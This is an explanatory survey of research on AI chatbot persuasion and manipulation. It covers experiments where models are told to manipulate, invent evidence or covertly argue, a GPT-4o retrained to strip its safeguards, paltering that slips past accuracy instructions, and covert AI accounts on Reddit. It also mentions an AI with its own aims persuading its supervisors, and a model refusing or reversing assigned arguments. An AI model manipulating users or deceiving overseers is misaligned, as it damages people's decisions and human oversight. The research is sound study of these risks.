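El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried to turn these ideas into definitions that developers could apply to a model's output. They call output rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince people by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They call it manipulative if it is likely to convince people by misrepresenting information or exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, in ways likely to damage the quality or independence of their decisions.

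They also separate two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from the way the persuasion works, and outcome harm comes from what the person then believes or does. In their view, manipulation always does process harm, even if the person ends up better off. Rational persuasion does none, but it can still lead to a bad outcome. In one of their examples, a person hears good arguments for giving a child a nutritious meal but has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

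They concentrate on process harm, partly because outcomes are hard to foresee. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. They also expect people to make worse choices when something has interfered with their reasoning, so reducing process harm should prevent some bad outcomes.

The researchers concede that the two kinds of persuasion are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite the proven benefits of exercise and shame a client about their body in the same session. The researchers' definitions also overlap, because relevant and accurate facts can misrepresent a subject when others are left out. They class this cherry-picking as a way of altering how a choice looks, a category they rank as riskier than personalisation but less risky than deception.

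### One smoker, four chatbots

Suppose a health service runs a chatbot that urges people to quit smoking. One user worries about money and her weight. The chatbot could argue with her in four ways.

The open version says at the start that it is trying to get her to quit. It gives her all the relevant arguments, including the risk of gaining weight, and everything it says is true. The selective version also says only true things, but its user model predicts that money will persuade her and that any mention of weight will put her off, so it talks about her savings and never mentions weight. The false version assures her that nobody gains weight after quitting. The flooding version sends 40 true claims in 15 minutes, full of figures and study names, which is more than she could check.

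None of the philosophers discusses this case, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from their definitions.

| Account | Open | Selective | False | Flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken strictly | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation, because she still reasons, though from a false premise | Manipulation only if she stops reasoning altogether |
| Hidden influence | Not manipulation | Manipulation if she couldn't easily discover the selection | Manipulation | Unclear, because she sees the volume but may not notice its effect |
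| Trickery | Not manipulation | Manipulation if the omission misleads her | Manipulation | Manipulation if the volume makes the case look stronger than it is |
| Pressure | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Manipulation if she gives in to make it stop |
| Negligence (Klenk) | Not manipulation if the aim is to show her the reasons | Manipulation if only the effect on her guided the selection | Manipulation if nobody cared whether the claim was true | Manipulation if nobody cared whether she could follow it |
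| El-Sayed and colleagues | Rational persuasion | A mixture | Manipulation | Manipulation if she can't understand it |

The open version passes every test in the table, though Tsai could still object if the woman hadn't asked for advice. Gorin's argument implies that even the open version would be manipulative if the health service were being honest only to win her trust and deceive her later.

The false version is clearly manipulative by any ordinary standard, but the strict bypassing account does not count it as manipulation, so that account is a poor test for chatbots. The pressure account does not count it either, though most of its supporters never meant it to cover every case. It is harder to judge a chatbot that gets the fact wrong by accident. Mills's manipulators know that their reasons are bad, and it is difficult to establish that a language model knows this. Klenk's account is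 more useful here because it allows us to ask whether the developers took enough care.

### Leaving things out

The accounts disagree most about the selective version, which leads with what matters to the smoker and hides something she might count against quitting. El-Sayed and colleagues see little wrong with the personalisation. They compare it to recommending a train for its speed to someone in a hurry and for its low emissions to someone who worries about the climate.

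Hiding the risk of weight gain is harder to defend. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) uses "rational manipulation" to mean persuading someone of a conclusion you sincerely hold while deliberately withholding a true fact that might lead them to reject it. The term applies only if the other person has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Breakey argues that this is usually wrong because it denies the person the chance to judge all the evidence they would consider relevant.

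Breakey allows persuaders to put their best arguments first and to leave others out for lack of time. Lack of time is a weaker excuse in a longer conversation, and a poor one for a chatbot that can write hundreds of words in seconds. Breakey also sees no manipulation in leaving out a fact that the other person already knows. For example, a smoker who gained weight during an earlier attempt to quit loses little if the chatbot doesn't mention that quitting can cause weight gain.

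On the hidden-influence account, it also matters how the chatbot learned about the user. Meat eaters who had just told Chalaguine and colleagues' chatbots their worries could easily guess why the conversation stayed on that subject. The university-fees system inferred its users' concerns, so they had little chance of working out why they got a particular argument. One system could therefore be manipulative while another that sent the same true sentences was not.

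### More than anyone can check

Flooding someone with claims is a realistic case. The unrestricted AI in the 2026 contest made about 37 claims per conversation, and checking them at two minutes each would take more than an hour.

El-Sayed and colleagues say that arguments in a language or jargon the listener can't understand are manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. The smoker's problem is slightly different. She may understand each sentence but be unable to weigh 40 of them, so her right to inspect the reasons is of little use to her.

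Whether this is manipulation depends partly on why large numbers of claims persuade people, which researchers have not settled. If each claim adds a little to the case and the reader weighs it sensibly, flooding her with facts is closer to thorough teaching. If she assumes that anyone with so many facts must be right, the chatbot is exploiting a mental shortcut, and both the trickery account and El-Sayed and colleagues' definition would support calling this manipulation. The same messages could therefore manipulate one reader and not another.

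She also can't tell whether she is talking to the flooding version or one that mixes in falsehoods. Suppose 11 of 37 claims are false, about the proportion in the most persuasive conversations of the 2025 experiments. If she makes a reasonable effort to check and picks three claims at random, she has about a one in three chance, (26 × 25 × 24) / (37 × 36 × 35), of finding all three true and being wrongly reassured.

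### Telling a model to manipulate

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* tested whether manipulative tactics make a model more persuasive. Its 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a choice between two food supplements. One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was told to use particular manipulative tactics. Another talked to a model that had the same kind of hidden goal but was not told to use those tactics, and was told not to deceive people or invent information. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

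The researchers looked for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and turning people against an outside group. In the policy conversations, a second model found at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the one without that instruction.

The model with the instructions gave more than three times as many manipulative replies as the other model, but this often made no detectable difference to the result. On public policy, both models were better than the cards at changing beliefs and winning petition signatures, but neither was significantly better than the other. On investments, the instructions helped the model strengthen views that people already leaned towards, but not change their minds or get them to invest their bonus. On health, the model with the instructions got more people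 to switch their preferred supplement than the other model or the cards did.

Some tactics may have backfired. In conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, people were less likely to change their beliefs or take the action it promoted. They were more likely to change their beliefs where it turned them against others or made them doubt their surroundings. But the researchers didn't assign individual tactics at random, so the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. They also tested many of these links without correcting for the number of tests, so some may be due to chance.

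The model without instructions to manipulate also concealed its goal and argued for one side, so on some accounts it was manipulating people too. The results therefore show more about adding pressure and fear to a one-sided case than about how manipulation compares with honest argument. Even then, with only about 1,100 people in each group per subject, a difference of 3 or 4 percentage points in how many people acted could easily have gone unnoticed.

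### Consent, disclosure and good causes

Consent can make some kinds of manipulation harmless. Theatre audiences let a play work on their emotions, and footballers accept that opponents will try to mislead them. Similarly, a smoker who downloads an app to help her quit has asked to be persuaded, and she might be just as happy for it to give her only reasons to quit.

However, agreeing to persuasion doesn't mean agreeing to every method. A practice fails Breakey's "sunlight test" if it works only while the other person doesn't understand it and hasn't agreed to it. One-sided encouragement could pass, since the app can announce it and still be useful. The lie about weight can't, because someone who had agreed to hear that particular lie would no longer believe it. The lie might still work if the person had agreed to hear falsehoods without knowing which ones, but few people would agree to that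 from a health service.

Disclosure requires less of the user. A chatbot can say that it is an AI, is trying to persuade her and leaves out the other side. Breakey accepts that people who know this can look for the missing arguments elsewhere, as they do with salespeople and politicians. But expectations often conflict. Patients expect doctors to recommend treatments, but also to tell them whatever they would want to know before deciding. A health service's chatbot has the same double role, and a line of small print at the start may not change how people interpret what it says.

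Telling people that an AI is trying to persuade them may also do little to reduce its influence. When conspiracy believers were told that the AI would try to change their minds, its effect was not detectably weaker. This is reassuring if the arguments are sound, because the AI can be honest about its aim and still persuade, but it also means that a warning may barely protect people from misleading arguments.

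The remaining defence is that the cause is good. Quitting smoking could save the user's life, which seems to matter more than whether a chatbot mentioned her weight. Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, and most people would forgive the interrogator. On one view, the manipulation still counts against the act, but the lives saved outweigh it. On another, manipulation in such a case is not wrong at all. If an honest method would also work, only the first view gives the interrogator a reason to prefer it.

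Breakey thinks good consequences can justify withholding evidence only in rare, urgent cases with very high stakes. Persuaders tend to overrate their own judgement, so many who are sure they know best will be wrong. A belief produced by withholding evidence is also fragile. A smoker who quits because she thinks she won't put on weight may start again when she does, and may then distrust the chatbot's true claims about cancer.

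Gorin is more permissive about a doctor who slants the description of a treatment to help a severely depressed patient make the choice the patient would endorse when well. Gorin thinks this is manipulation but isn't wrong, because the illness has made the patient less responsive to reasons and the patient has good reason to make that choice. To justify manipulating the smoker on the same grounds, a chatbot would have to know that she is one of the many smokers who want to quit and can't. Her refusal to quit is poor evidence that she can't reason about it.

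A good cause justifies manipulation only if honest argument would do less good, and there is little evidence that it would. In the 2025 political experiments, a model told to fabricate information was no more persuasive, though that test was weak. Google DeepMind's result on health suggests that honest argument is less effective, but the participants were choosing between two invented products after a few minutes' chat.

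## How great is the risk outside experiments?

Outside an experiment, few people will spend 14 minutes arguing with a stranger's chatbot, so the danger from campaigns that use chatbots to persuade voters looks small for now. The danger looks greater where people already ask a chatbot for advice, because whoever controls the chatbot doesn't have to get their attention first.

### Getting people to listen

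*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Zhongren Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between receiving a persuasive message and accepting it. Experiments on language models mostly measure acceptance, because researchers pay participants to receive the message. In one of the team's own studies, participants had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds before continuing the survey.

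Outside an experiment, a voter can ignore a chatbot's first message. Someone who does reply can leave after a minute, before seeing most of the chatbot's claims. Someone who hears the whole case may well hear the opposite case the next day from a rival campaign or a relative. According to a comment from Science Media Centre Spain, the participants in Lin and colleagues' election experiments had volunteered, unlike voters who get a campaign's text.

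Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. The costs support this. A language model's text is almost free, but Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that chatbots would cost a campaign $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. A budget of $1 million would therefore persuade roughly 13,000 to 21,000 people instead of 10,000. Chatbots would save at most about half the cost per voter, because the campaign would still have to pay to reach people.

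Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention and trust the AI by default. Tadepalli also suspects that people willing to take part don't hold their beliefs very strongly. This last point is doubtful, because the conspiracy experiments recruited people who believed a theory and could say why, and many of them still changed their minds. The point about attention is much stronger, and one large experiment has now tested it.

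### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group got a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second got the same chatbot without the secret persuasion. The third got the same version as the second, then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

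Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effect was 1 percentage point for the covert argument and 21 for the open conversation.

The covert chatbot had to wait until economic policy came up, and someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets can easily go two months without mentioning it. The average effect would be the same whether the arguments had moved every user by 0.034 standard deviations or had moved a tenth of them by 0.34 and never reached the rest. In the second case, the covert arguments would have been about as persuasive as the open conversation, and a lack of opportunity would explain nearly all of the gap. The need for secrecy must also have limited the chatbot, since users soon notice when one keeps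 arguing for the same position.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because chatbots can't force users into an openly persuasive conversation. Their evidence is the best the sceptics have, because it comes from a randomised experiment in which users largely decided what to talk about.

The study doesn't rule out every danger. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of nearly 0.09 standard deviations, so the true covert effect could be zero or more than three times the estimate. (Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow this range.) The open conversation came at the end of the eight weeks, so its effect probably had less time to fade than the covert effect. The chatbot also never raised the policy itself. One that steered conversations towards its subject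 would have more chances to argue, but users would be more likely to notice. The effect could also be larger on subjects that people often bring to a chatbot, such as their health or what to buy.

### Effect times reach

A rough way to connect the experiments with real life is to multiply the effect of a conversation by the share of people who have one:

overall change = share reached × average effect on those reached

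In the 2026 contest with human experts, a conversation with the AI shifted agreement by 12.9 points immediately and by 1.9 points when measured some months later. If 1% of an electorate had such a conversation, its average agreement would shift by 0.129 points at first (0.01 × 12.9) and by 0.019 points later (0.01 × 1.9).

| Share of the electorate reached | Overall change at once (pp) | Overall change months later (pp) |
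|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| 1% | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 0.95 |

To move average opinion by one point, a campaign would have to hold conversations with about 8% of the electorate just before the vote, or with about 53% if it held them months earlier.

These are points of agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, so they can't be converted directly into votes. The calculation also assumes that the people reached respond like paid participants and that no one argues the other side. Suppose a rival with an equally persuasive chatbot reaches 8% of the electorate while the campaign reaches 10%. If the two effects offset each other, the net change is (0.10 − 0.08) × 12.9 = 0.26 points, a fifth of what the campaign would have achieved unopposed.

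### What campaigns have managed

American campaigns tried conversational AI in the 2026 midterm elections. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how a campaign loads its speeches, press releases and website into a chatbot, which then texts voters and answers whoever replies. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts. About 400 people, or 1.7%, had a conversation with the chatbot. Vector Political, a firm that trains such chatbots, sent over 3 million texts, which led to more than 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2%.

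Few people answered, but Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, says that 10% to 20% of those who reply stay for at least an hour, far longer than the typical conversation in the experiments. Santalucia watched one woman tell the chatbot about coming to terms with her parents' racism. She wrote that she had never told anyone about it.

Parsi's 400 conversations seem unlikely to have won many votes. David Rand told the news agency AFP that about one in 25 American participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments switched their voting intention (Vanguard, *AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). At that rate, the conversations would have won over 16 people. This estimate is generous because it counts every switch as a gain for Parsi and treats intentions as votes. But the software also scored each person's support for the candidate, which shows a campaign whom to contact again, so a chatbot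 can help to mobilise supporters even if it changes no minds.

Tadepalli reads the midterms as evidence that persuasion in experiments doesn't carry over to the real world. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it by Republicans, who lost badly. Tadepalli argues that if the ads had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

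Most of that evidence is not about argument. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the midterms*, many of the ads used altered photos and videos or showed scenes too absurd to believe. A video of a candidate defacing a Bible with a crayon gives viewers little evidence and can't respond to their objections.

An effect of the expected size would also be too small to detect in the election result. If a campaign had texted every voter and 1.7% had replied, the calculation above gives an overall change of about 0.2 points, even if the conversations were as persuasive as those in the experiments. A four-point polling error would hide that change. So although the midterms are good evidence that campaigns reached few people, we can learn little from them about how persuasive the conversations were.

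### Influence operations

Foreign governments have used language models mostly to write more material. DiResta (2026) reports in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, used it to mass-produce articles. CNA describes a Russian state-backed operation with more than 150,000 posts on X and an Iranian-linked one that published about 100 articles under invented names.

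Influence operations that used AI had trouble finding readers. Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, found that three China-linked groups of accounts drew most of their attention from within their own circles. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on operations using its models, in which none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Tadepalli also notes that many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts. AI has solved these operations' shortage of writers, but that shortage was apparently not what limited their reach.

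Mass posting is a poor test of persuasive conversation, however. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert operations now also use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public. Researchers can count posts on X but can't see private messages. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told CNA that some attempts to sway the midterms may have gone unnoticed, and that people who were targeted have a reason to keep quiet. The UK AI Security Institute has found little evidence so far that anyone is using conversational AI for malicious persuasion at scale, but warns that this may change.

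### The experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich had AI-run accounts join debates on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it, without telling the other users. The AI's comments were better than humans' at changing minds, according to Gülen (2025), in *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade*.

The forum's users had never agreed to take part in the experiment, and the researchers stopped it after an outcry over its ethics. Reddit then authorised the moderators to release an archive of the AI's comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used the archive in *How Far Did They Go?* to study the AI's tactics, including the identities its accounts adopted and how they signalled authority. Someone who is swayed by who a commenter claims to be is responding to more than the argument, so not all of the AI's success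 counts as persuasion by argument alone.

The r/ChangeMyView experiment weakens the claim that AI persuades only people whom researchers have paid to listen. But people who post there have asked to hear opposing arguments, while campaigns struggle to get people to listen. The experiment also compares AI with humans only roughly, because ordinary commenters choose which posts to answer and how much effort to make. The paid experts in the 2026 contest are a better comparison.

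### Where small numbers are enough

Even a tiny average change across an electorate can decide an election. Political advertising probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, but Vargiu and Nai, in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that shifts of this size can matter a great deal in close races. If the 16 voters in Parsi's case had all come from the opponent, the gap between the candidates would have changed by 32 votes. That would decide very few elections, but a campaign can't know in advance which ones, and a small advantage repeated across hundreds of seats will occasionally change a result.

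Repeated contact might build up a larger effect. If each conversation had a lasting effect of 1.9 points and these effects added up, ten conversations on the same issue would have a lasting effect of 19 points. No experiment has shown that they do add up, and there is reason to doubt it because people run out of new arguments to hear and may tire of the subject. Velez and colleagues' result is also weak evidence against it, though their chatbot may have had few chances to repeat itself.

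A persuader may also need to persuade only a few people. Suppose a planning committee is split three to two against a new warehouse. The developer needs to change only one member's mind. Getting the attention of five people costs far less than reaching an electorate, and a model could spend hours preparing for each of them.

People in such positions often know the subject and have colleagues and opponents who will argue with them. But their knowledge may give them only limited protection. In the 2026 contest, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. However, the participants were members of the public whose answers had no practical consequences. An AI system with its own aims might also persuade its human supervisors to approve something they should stop.

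### When people come for advice

Simon's bottleneck largely disappears when the user starts the conversation. Someone who asks a chatbot which running shoes to buy has given it their attention, usually trusts it enough to ask, and often hears from nobody else before choosing.

Brian Jay Tang and Kang Shin, computer scientists at the University of Michigan, built a chatbot to see what an advertiser could do with this, and describe the study in The Media Online. They asked 179 people, who didn't know the study was about advertising, to complete everyday tasks with one of three chatbots. One was ordinary, one put personalised advertisements in its answers without saying so, and one included advertisements but labelled them. A participant who asked for a diet and exercise plan, for example, might get a recommendation for a particular calorie-counting app.

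Many participants said the chatbot had affected their decisions, and some said they had left the decision entirely to it. The advertisements made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse at many of the tasks, yet many users preferred the answers with advertisements and found them friendlier and more helpful. Labels didn't reliably protect users, since half of those who got labelled advertisements said they hadn't noticed any advertising language. The study is small, and people's own accounts of what influenced them aren't very reliable.

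The book experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* provide firmer evidence, because the researchers recorded what people chose. None of the 2,012 participants knew that a fifth of the catalogue was sponsored. In the most effective condition, 61% chose a sponsored book.

The person giving the advice may not have intended to persuade anyone. Portfolio's *Észrevétlenül terelhetik a reklámok az AI gyógyszerajánlásait* (2026) reports that researchers at Harvard Medical School and Mount Sinai tested how advertisements affect a model's own recommendations. They gave 12 models descriptions of medical cases and asked which drug to choose. In the main experiment, with 13 prescription cases, they put a product description marked as an advertisement at the start of the message. The share of answers that chose the advertised drug rose from 35.0% to 47.6%.

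Results varied widely around the average. The rise was between 22 and 35 points for the Gemini models and between 3 and 18 for OpenAI's, while Anthropic's ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 9. In four combinations of model and case, the advertisement raised the share from 0% to 100%. No patients took part, so the study doesn't show that anyone would take the wrong drug. But a doctor who asked for advice would see only a recommendation and the reasons for it, and those reasons could all be true even if the advertisement had determined which drug they supported.

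Companies have an obvious motive to sell this kind of influence. OpenAI has begun putting advertisements in ChatGPT, but has said it won't let them alter the chatbot's replies. Tang and Shin think personalised advertisements within the replies are only a short step away.

### Who decides what a chatbot argues for

Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Unlike a campaign, the company behind a popular chatbot doesn't need to text its users to reach them. It could change one instruction and alter the arguments its chatbot makes in all of its conversations on the same day.

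*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models instructed to argue for a side with models that answered political questions as they normally would. The instructions made the models much more persuasive. Without them, the researchers found no effect, and their margin of error excluded even the smallest effect they had decided beforehand would matter. This is reassuring about accidental bias in today's chatbots, at least over a single conversation. It also means that most of the danger depends on what the people writing the instructions decide to do.

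The small covert effect that Velez and colleagues found could matter more if a chatbot had many users. Suppose half of an electorate used one chatbot, and it secretly shifted its users by 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The electorate as a whole would shift by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 points. If an outside campaign persuaded 1% of the electorate to have an open conversation that shifted them by 21 points, the overall shift would be 0.01 × 21 = 0.21 points. The covert method would move the electorate more than twice as far, even though its effect per person was 21 times smaller.

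Half a point is still no more than ordinary political advertising might achieve, and the covert effect is so uncertain that it could be zero. A company would also take a serious risk to achieve it, because employees might object or leak the instruction, and users could move to a competitor. But voters can see advertisements and opponents can reply to them, whereas opponents can't reply to an argument in a private chat unless they know about it.

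Competition between chatbots would limit this power if their owners leaned in different directions, since the effects would partly cancel out. It would help less on questions where the owners' interests agree, such as how strictly governments should regulate AI companies, or in a country whose government could put pressure on all the available chatbots. In both cases people would hear the same side whichever chatbot they asked.

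## Which safeguards work against harmful persuasion by argument?

A safeguard against harmful persuasion should not weaken honest argument, which is hard because the two look much the same. A chatbot that talks someone into a conspiracy theory gives reasons, cites evidence and answers objections, just like one that talks someone out of it. Anything that makes chatbots less persuasive overall weakens both. Measures that focus on whether claims are true have done better in experiments, but they need the cooperation of whoever runs the chatbot, and they are much less effective against arguments that are true but one-sided.

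### Talking people into conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. In every experiment except the third, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence. An automated fact-check classed about nine in ten of the theories as false.

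The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that had lost nearly all its safeguards through extra training. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size could easily be due to chance. The experiment had no control group, because earlier participants had barely changed their beliefs after a neutral chat. A drift of about a point, like the one in *Just the Facts*, would be too small to explain either change.

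Arguing for the truth did have one advantage, which was that it more often changed beliefs by a large amount. Belief moved by 40 points or more for 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory, but for only 7% of those who heard the case for it.

A company that relied on user ratings would probably miss this kind of harm, because people showed little sign of noticing that the model was misleading them. They rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.84 for the model that argued against their theory. They also said they had learned more from the misleading model, and their trust in AI rose more after using it. A likely reason is that they already half believed the theory, so its arguments supported what they thought.

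### Telling the model to be accurate

The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o with OpenAI's normal safeguards, and the safeguards made no detectable difference. In the third, the researchers told the same model to always use accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth tested four newer models, again with permission to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to promote the theory.

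| Model | Conversations in which it tried to | Share of its supporting claims that were false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
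| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

The accuracy instruction cut GPT-4o's harmful effect by about three-fifths but only slightly reduced its useful one. When GPT-4o argued against a theory, belief fell by 11.0 points with the instruction and 12.9 points without it. Few other safeguards reduce harmful persuasion while leaving useful persuasion largely intact.

The instruction worked partly by stopping GPT-4o from arguing for the theory in about 15% of conversations. Often the model began to set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, GPT-4o argued for the theory as told, but raised belief by only about 7.6 points, 64% of its earlier effect.

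Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the conversations in which the model didn't comply. Their figures suggest that weaker arguments mattered at least as much. If the model had complied every time and moved people by 7.6 points, the effect would still have fallen by 4.3 points, out of a total drop of roughly 7.3. This split is approximate because the theories GPT-4o gave up on may have been the hardest to defend.

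The third experiment also recruited its own participants, who were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second, so the comparison between the two isn't randomised. The researchers call the result exploratory. But age didn't predict how much people's views changed, and the drop was large, so the difference in samples probably doesn't explain it.

The wording of such an instruction matters. In the 2025 political experiments, GPT-4o became less accurate when prompted to give plenty of facts and more accurate when prompted to give true ones. The model could evidently distinguish many of its false claims from its true ones when prompted to.

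### Who can give the instruction, and what gets past it

The company that trains a model can build in a requirement to be accurate, and a developer who builds a product on the model can add one to the product's hidden instructions. A health service could do this now. But a propagandist who writes the instructions can leave the requirement out or ask for lies. The company can refuse to serve that customer, but it can't control a copy of a model that someone else has retrained to remove the safeguards, as in the first experiment.

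A model can mislead people even when it follows the accuracy instruction. GPT-4o still raised belief by 4.6 points under that instruction while making few false claims. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a chatbot could truthfully say that NASA erased its original tapes of the first moon landing without mentioning that other recordings of the broadcast survive.

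In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory still rose by 11.5 points with the standard GPT-4o and by 5.1 points with the accuracy instruction. Software that checked each claim separately would have passed most of the claims in these conversations.

Telling a model to be truthful is a safeguard well suited to conspiracy theories, because most of them are false and accurate facts tend to count against them. But it is easy to write an accurate case for either side of a tax policy, and telling a model to be truthful would not stop it from presenting only one side.

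### Models that won't do it

GPT-5.2 mostly didn't promote the theories, even though it was prompted to and allowed to lie. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and declined in another 15.6%. Since the prompt had no instruction to be accurate, this behaviour must have come from how OpenAI built the model. The other three models usually complied and changed beliefs more than GPT-4o had.

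Models that invented more evidence were not clearly more persuasive. Claude made false claims about half as often as Gemini and was, if anything, more persuasive. That fits the earlier finding that people respond to the number of claims whether or not they are true, though three models are too few to establish it. All four models now have successors, so the ranking is weak evidence of which company's products are safest today.

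Refusal also has drawbacks. A novelist or a debating student may have a good reason to want the strongest case for a false theory, and GPT-5.2 would often have argued against the theory instead. The fact-check also classed 2% of the participants' theories as true, and a model that argued against every theory would mislead people about those.

People's caution about what they post seems to give others some protection. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to post it. The proportion who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points among those who heard the case against it. Among those who heard the case for it from Claude, Grok or Gemini, the proportion rose by between 4 and 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant.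 Perhaps people will entertain a strange idea privately but don't want to look foolish in public. Nobody posted anything, so real behaviour could be different.

### Correcting the claims afterwards

Everyone who had talked to a model promoting a theory got a correction before leaving. They read that the AI might have used false information, then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o that had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim.

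In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level. One participant's belief that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the first conversation and fell to 10 after the correction.

Correction also passes the test of not undoing the effects of honest argument. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against their theory also had a correcting conversation, which did not reverse the effect of that case. This is probably because the correcting model targeted false claims, and arguments against a false theory don't need many of them.

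Correcting false claims this way would be much harder outside an experiment. In the study, the researchers supplied the correction minutes after the false claims, and the correcting model had access to everything the first one had written. Only the two parties to a private chat and the company that hosts it have the transcript. If a misleading chatbot raises belief by 13.6 points and a correction lowers it by 19.2, the correction also has to reach about 71% (13.6 / 19.2) of the people affected to bring average belief back to where it was. The researchers measured belief straight after the correction, so it isn't clear how long the effect lasts.

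Showing people the opposing case is more practical, because its writer doesn't need to know what the chatbot told them. But the false case and the true case moved these undecided people about equally far, so someone who heard both might end up roughly where they began. That would prevent harm from the false case but also cancel the benefit of the true one. In Kalla and Broockman's canvassing experiments, an opposing advertisement didn't eliminate the effect of a conversation, which suggests that a short general reply may not be enough. There is much better evidence for rebutting the specific false claims.

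### Labels, speed limits and lessons in checking

The EU's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content, and bills in the US Congress have proposed something similar. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

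The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the result by 0.1 points, with a margin of error from −1.7 to +2.0. Even at the favourable end of that range, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the effect. Of the people who saw the AI label, 95% believed it, so they hadn't overlooked it. Older people, however, responded less to a message labelled as AI-written than to one labelled as human-written.

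*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author. But people's ratings of an argument are a poor guide to whether it changed their minds, so Gallegos and colleagues' measure is more useful.

Their participants read a single message about a subject on which few had strong views, but labels seem no more effective in conversation. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the experiment that PsyPost described, neither the AI label nor a humanlike tone made a significant difference. Warning conspiracy believers of the AI's aim has worked no better. There are still good reasons to tell people that they are talking to an AI. But even an effective label would not help people tell honest messages from misleading ones, because both would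 carry it.

A cap on length and speed has the same fault. The AI lost 4.2 points when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed it to a debater's pace, but a cap would equally hold back a chatbot correcting a dangerous belief about medicine. Users who wanted a full answer would probably switch to a product without the cap.

The evidence on teaching people to check claims is indirect. In the first three experiments by Costello and colleagues, a participant saw about 12 checkable claims that bore on their theory, too many to look up in a conversation that typically lasted five or six minutes. Across the four experiments, frequent AI users were harder to persuade, as were more educated people, though to a smaller degree. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade.

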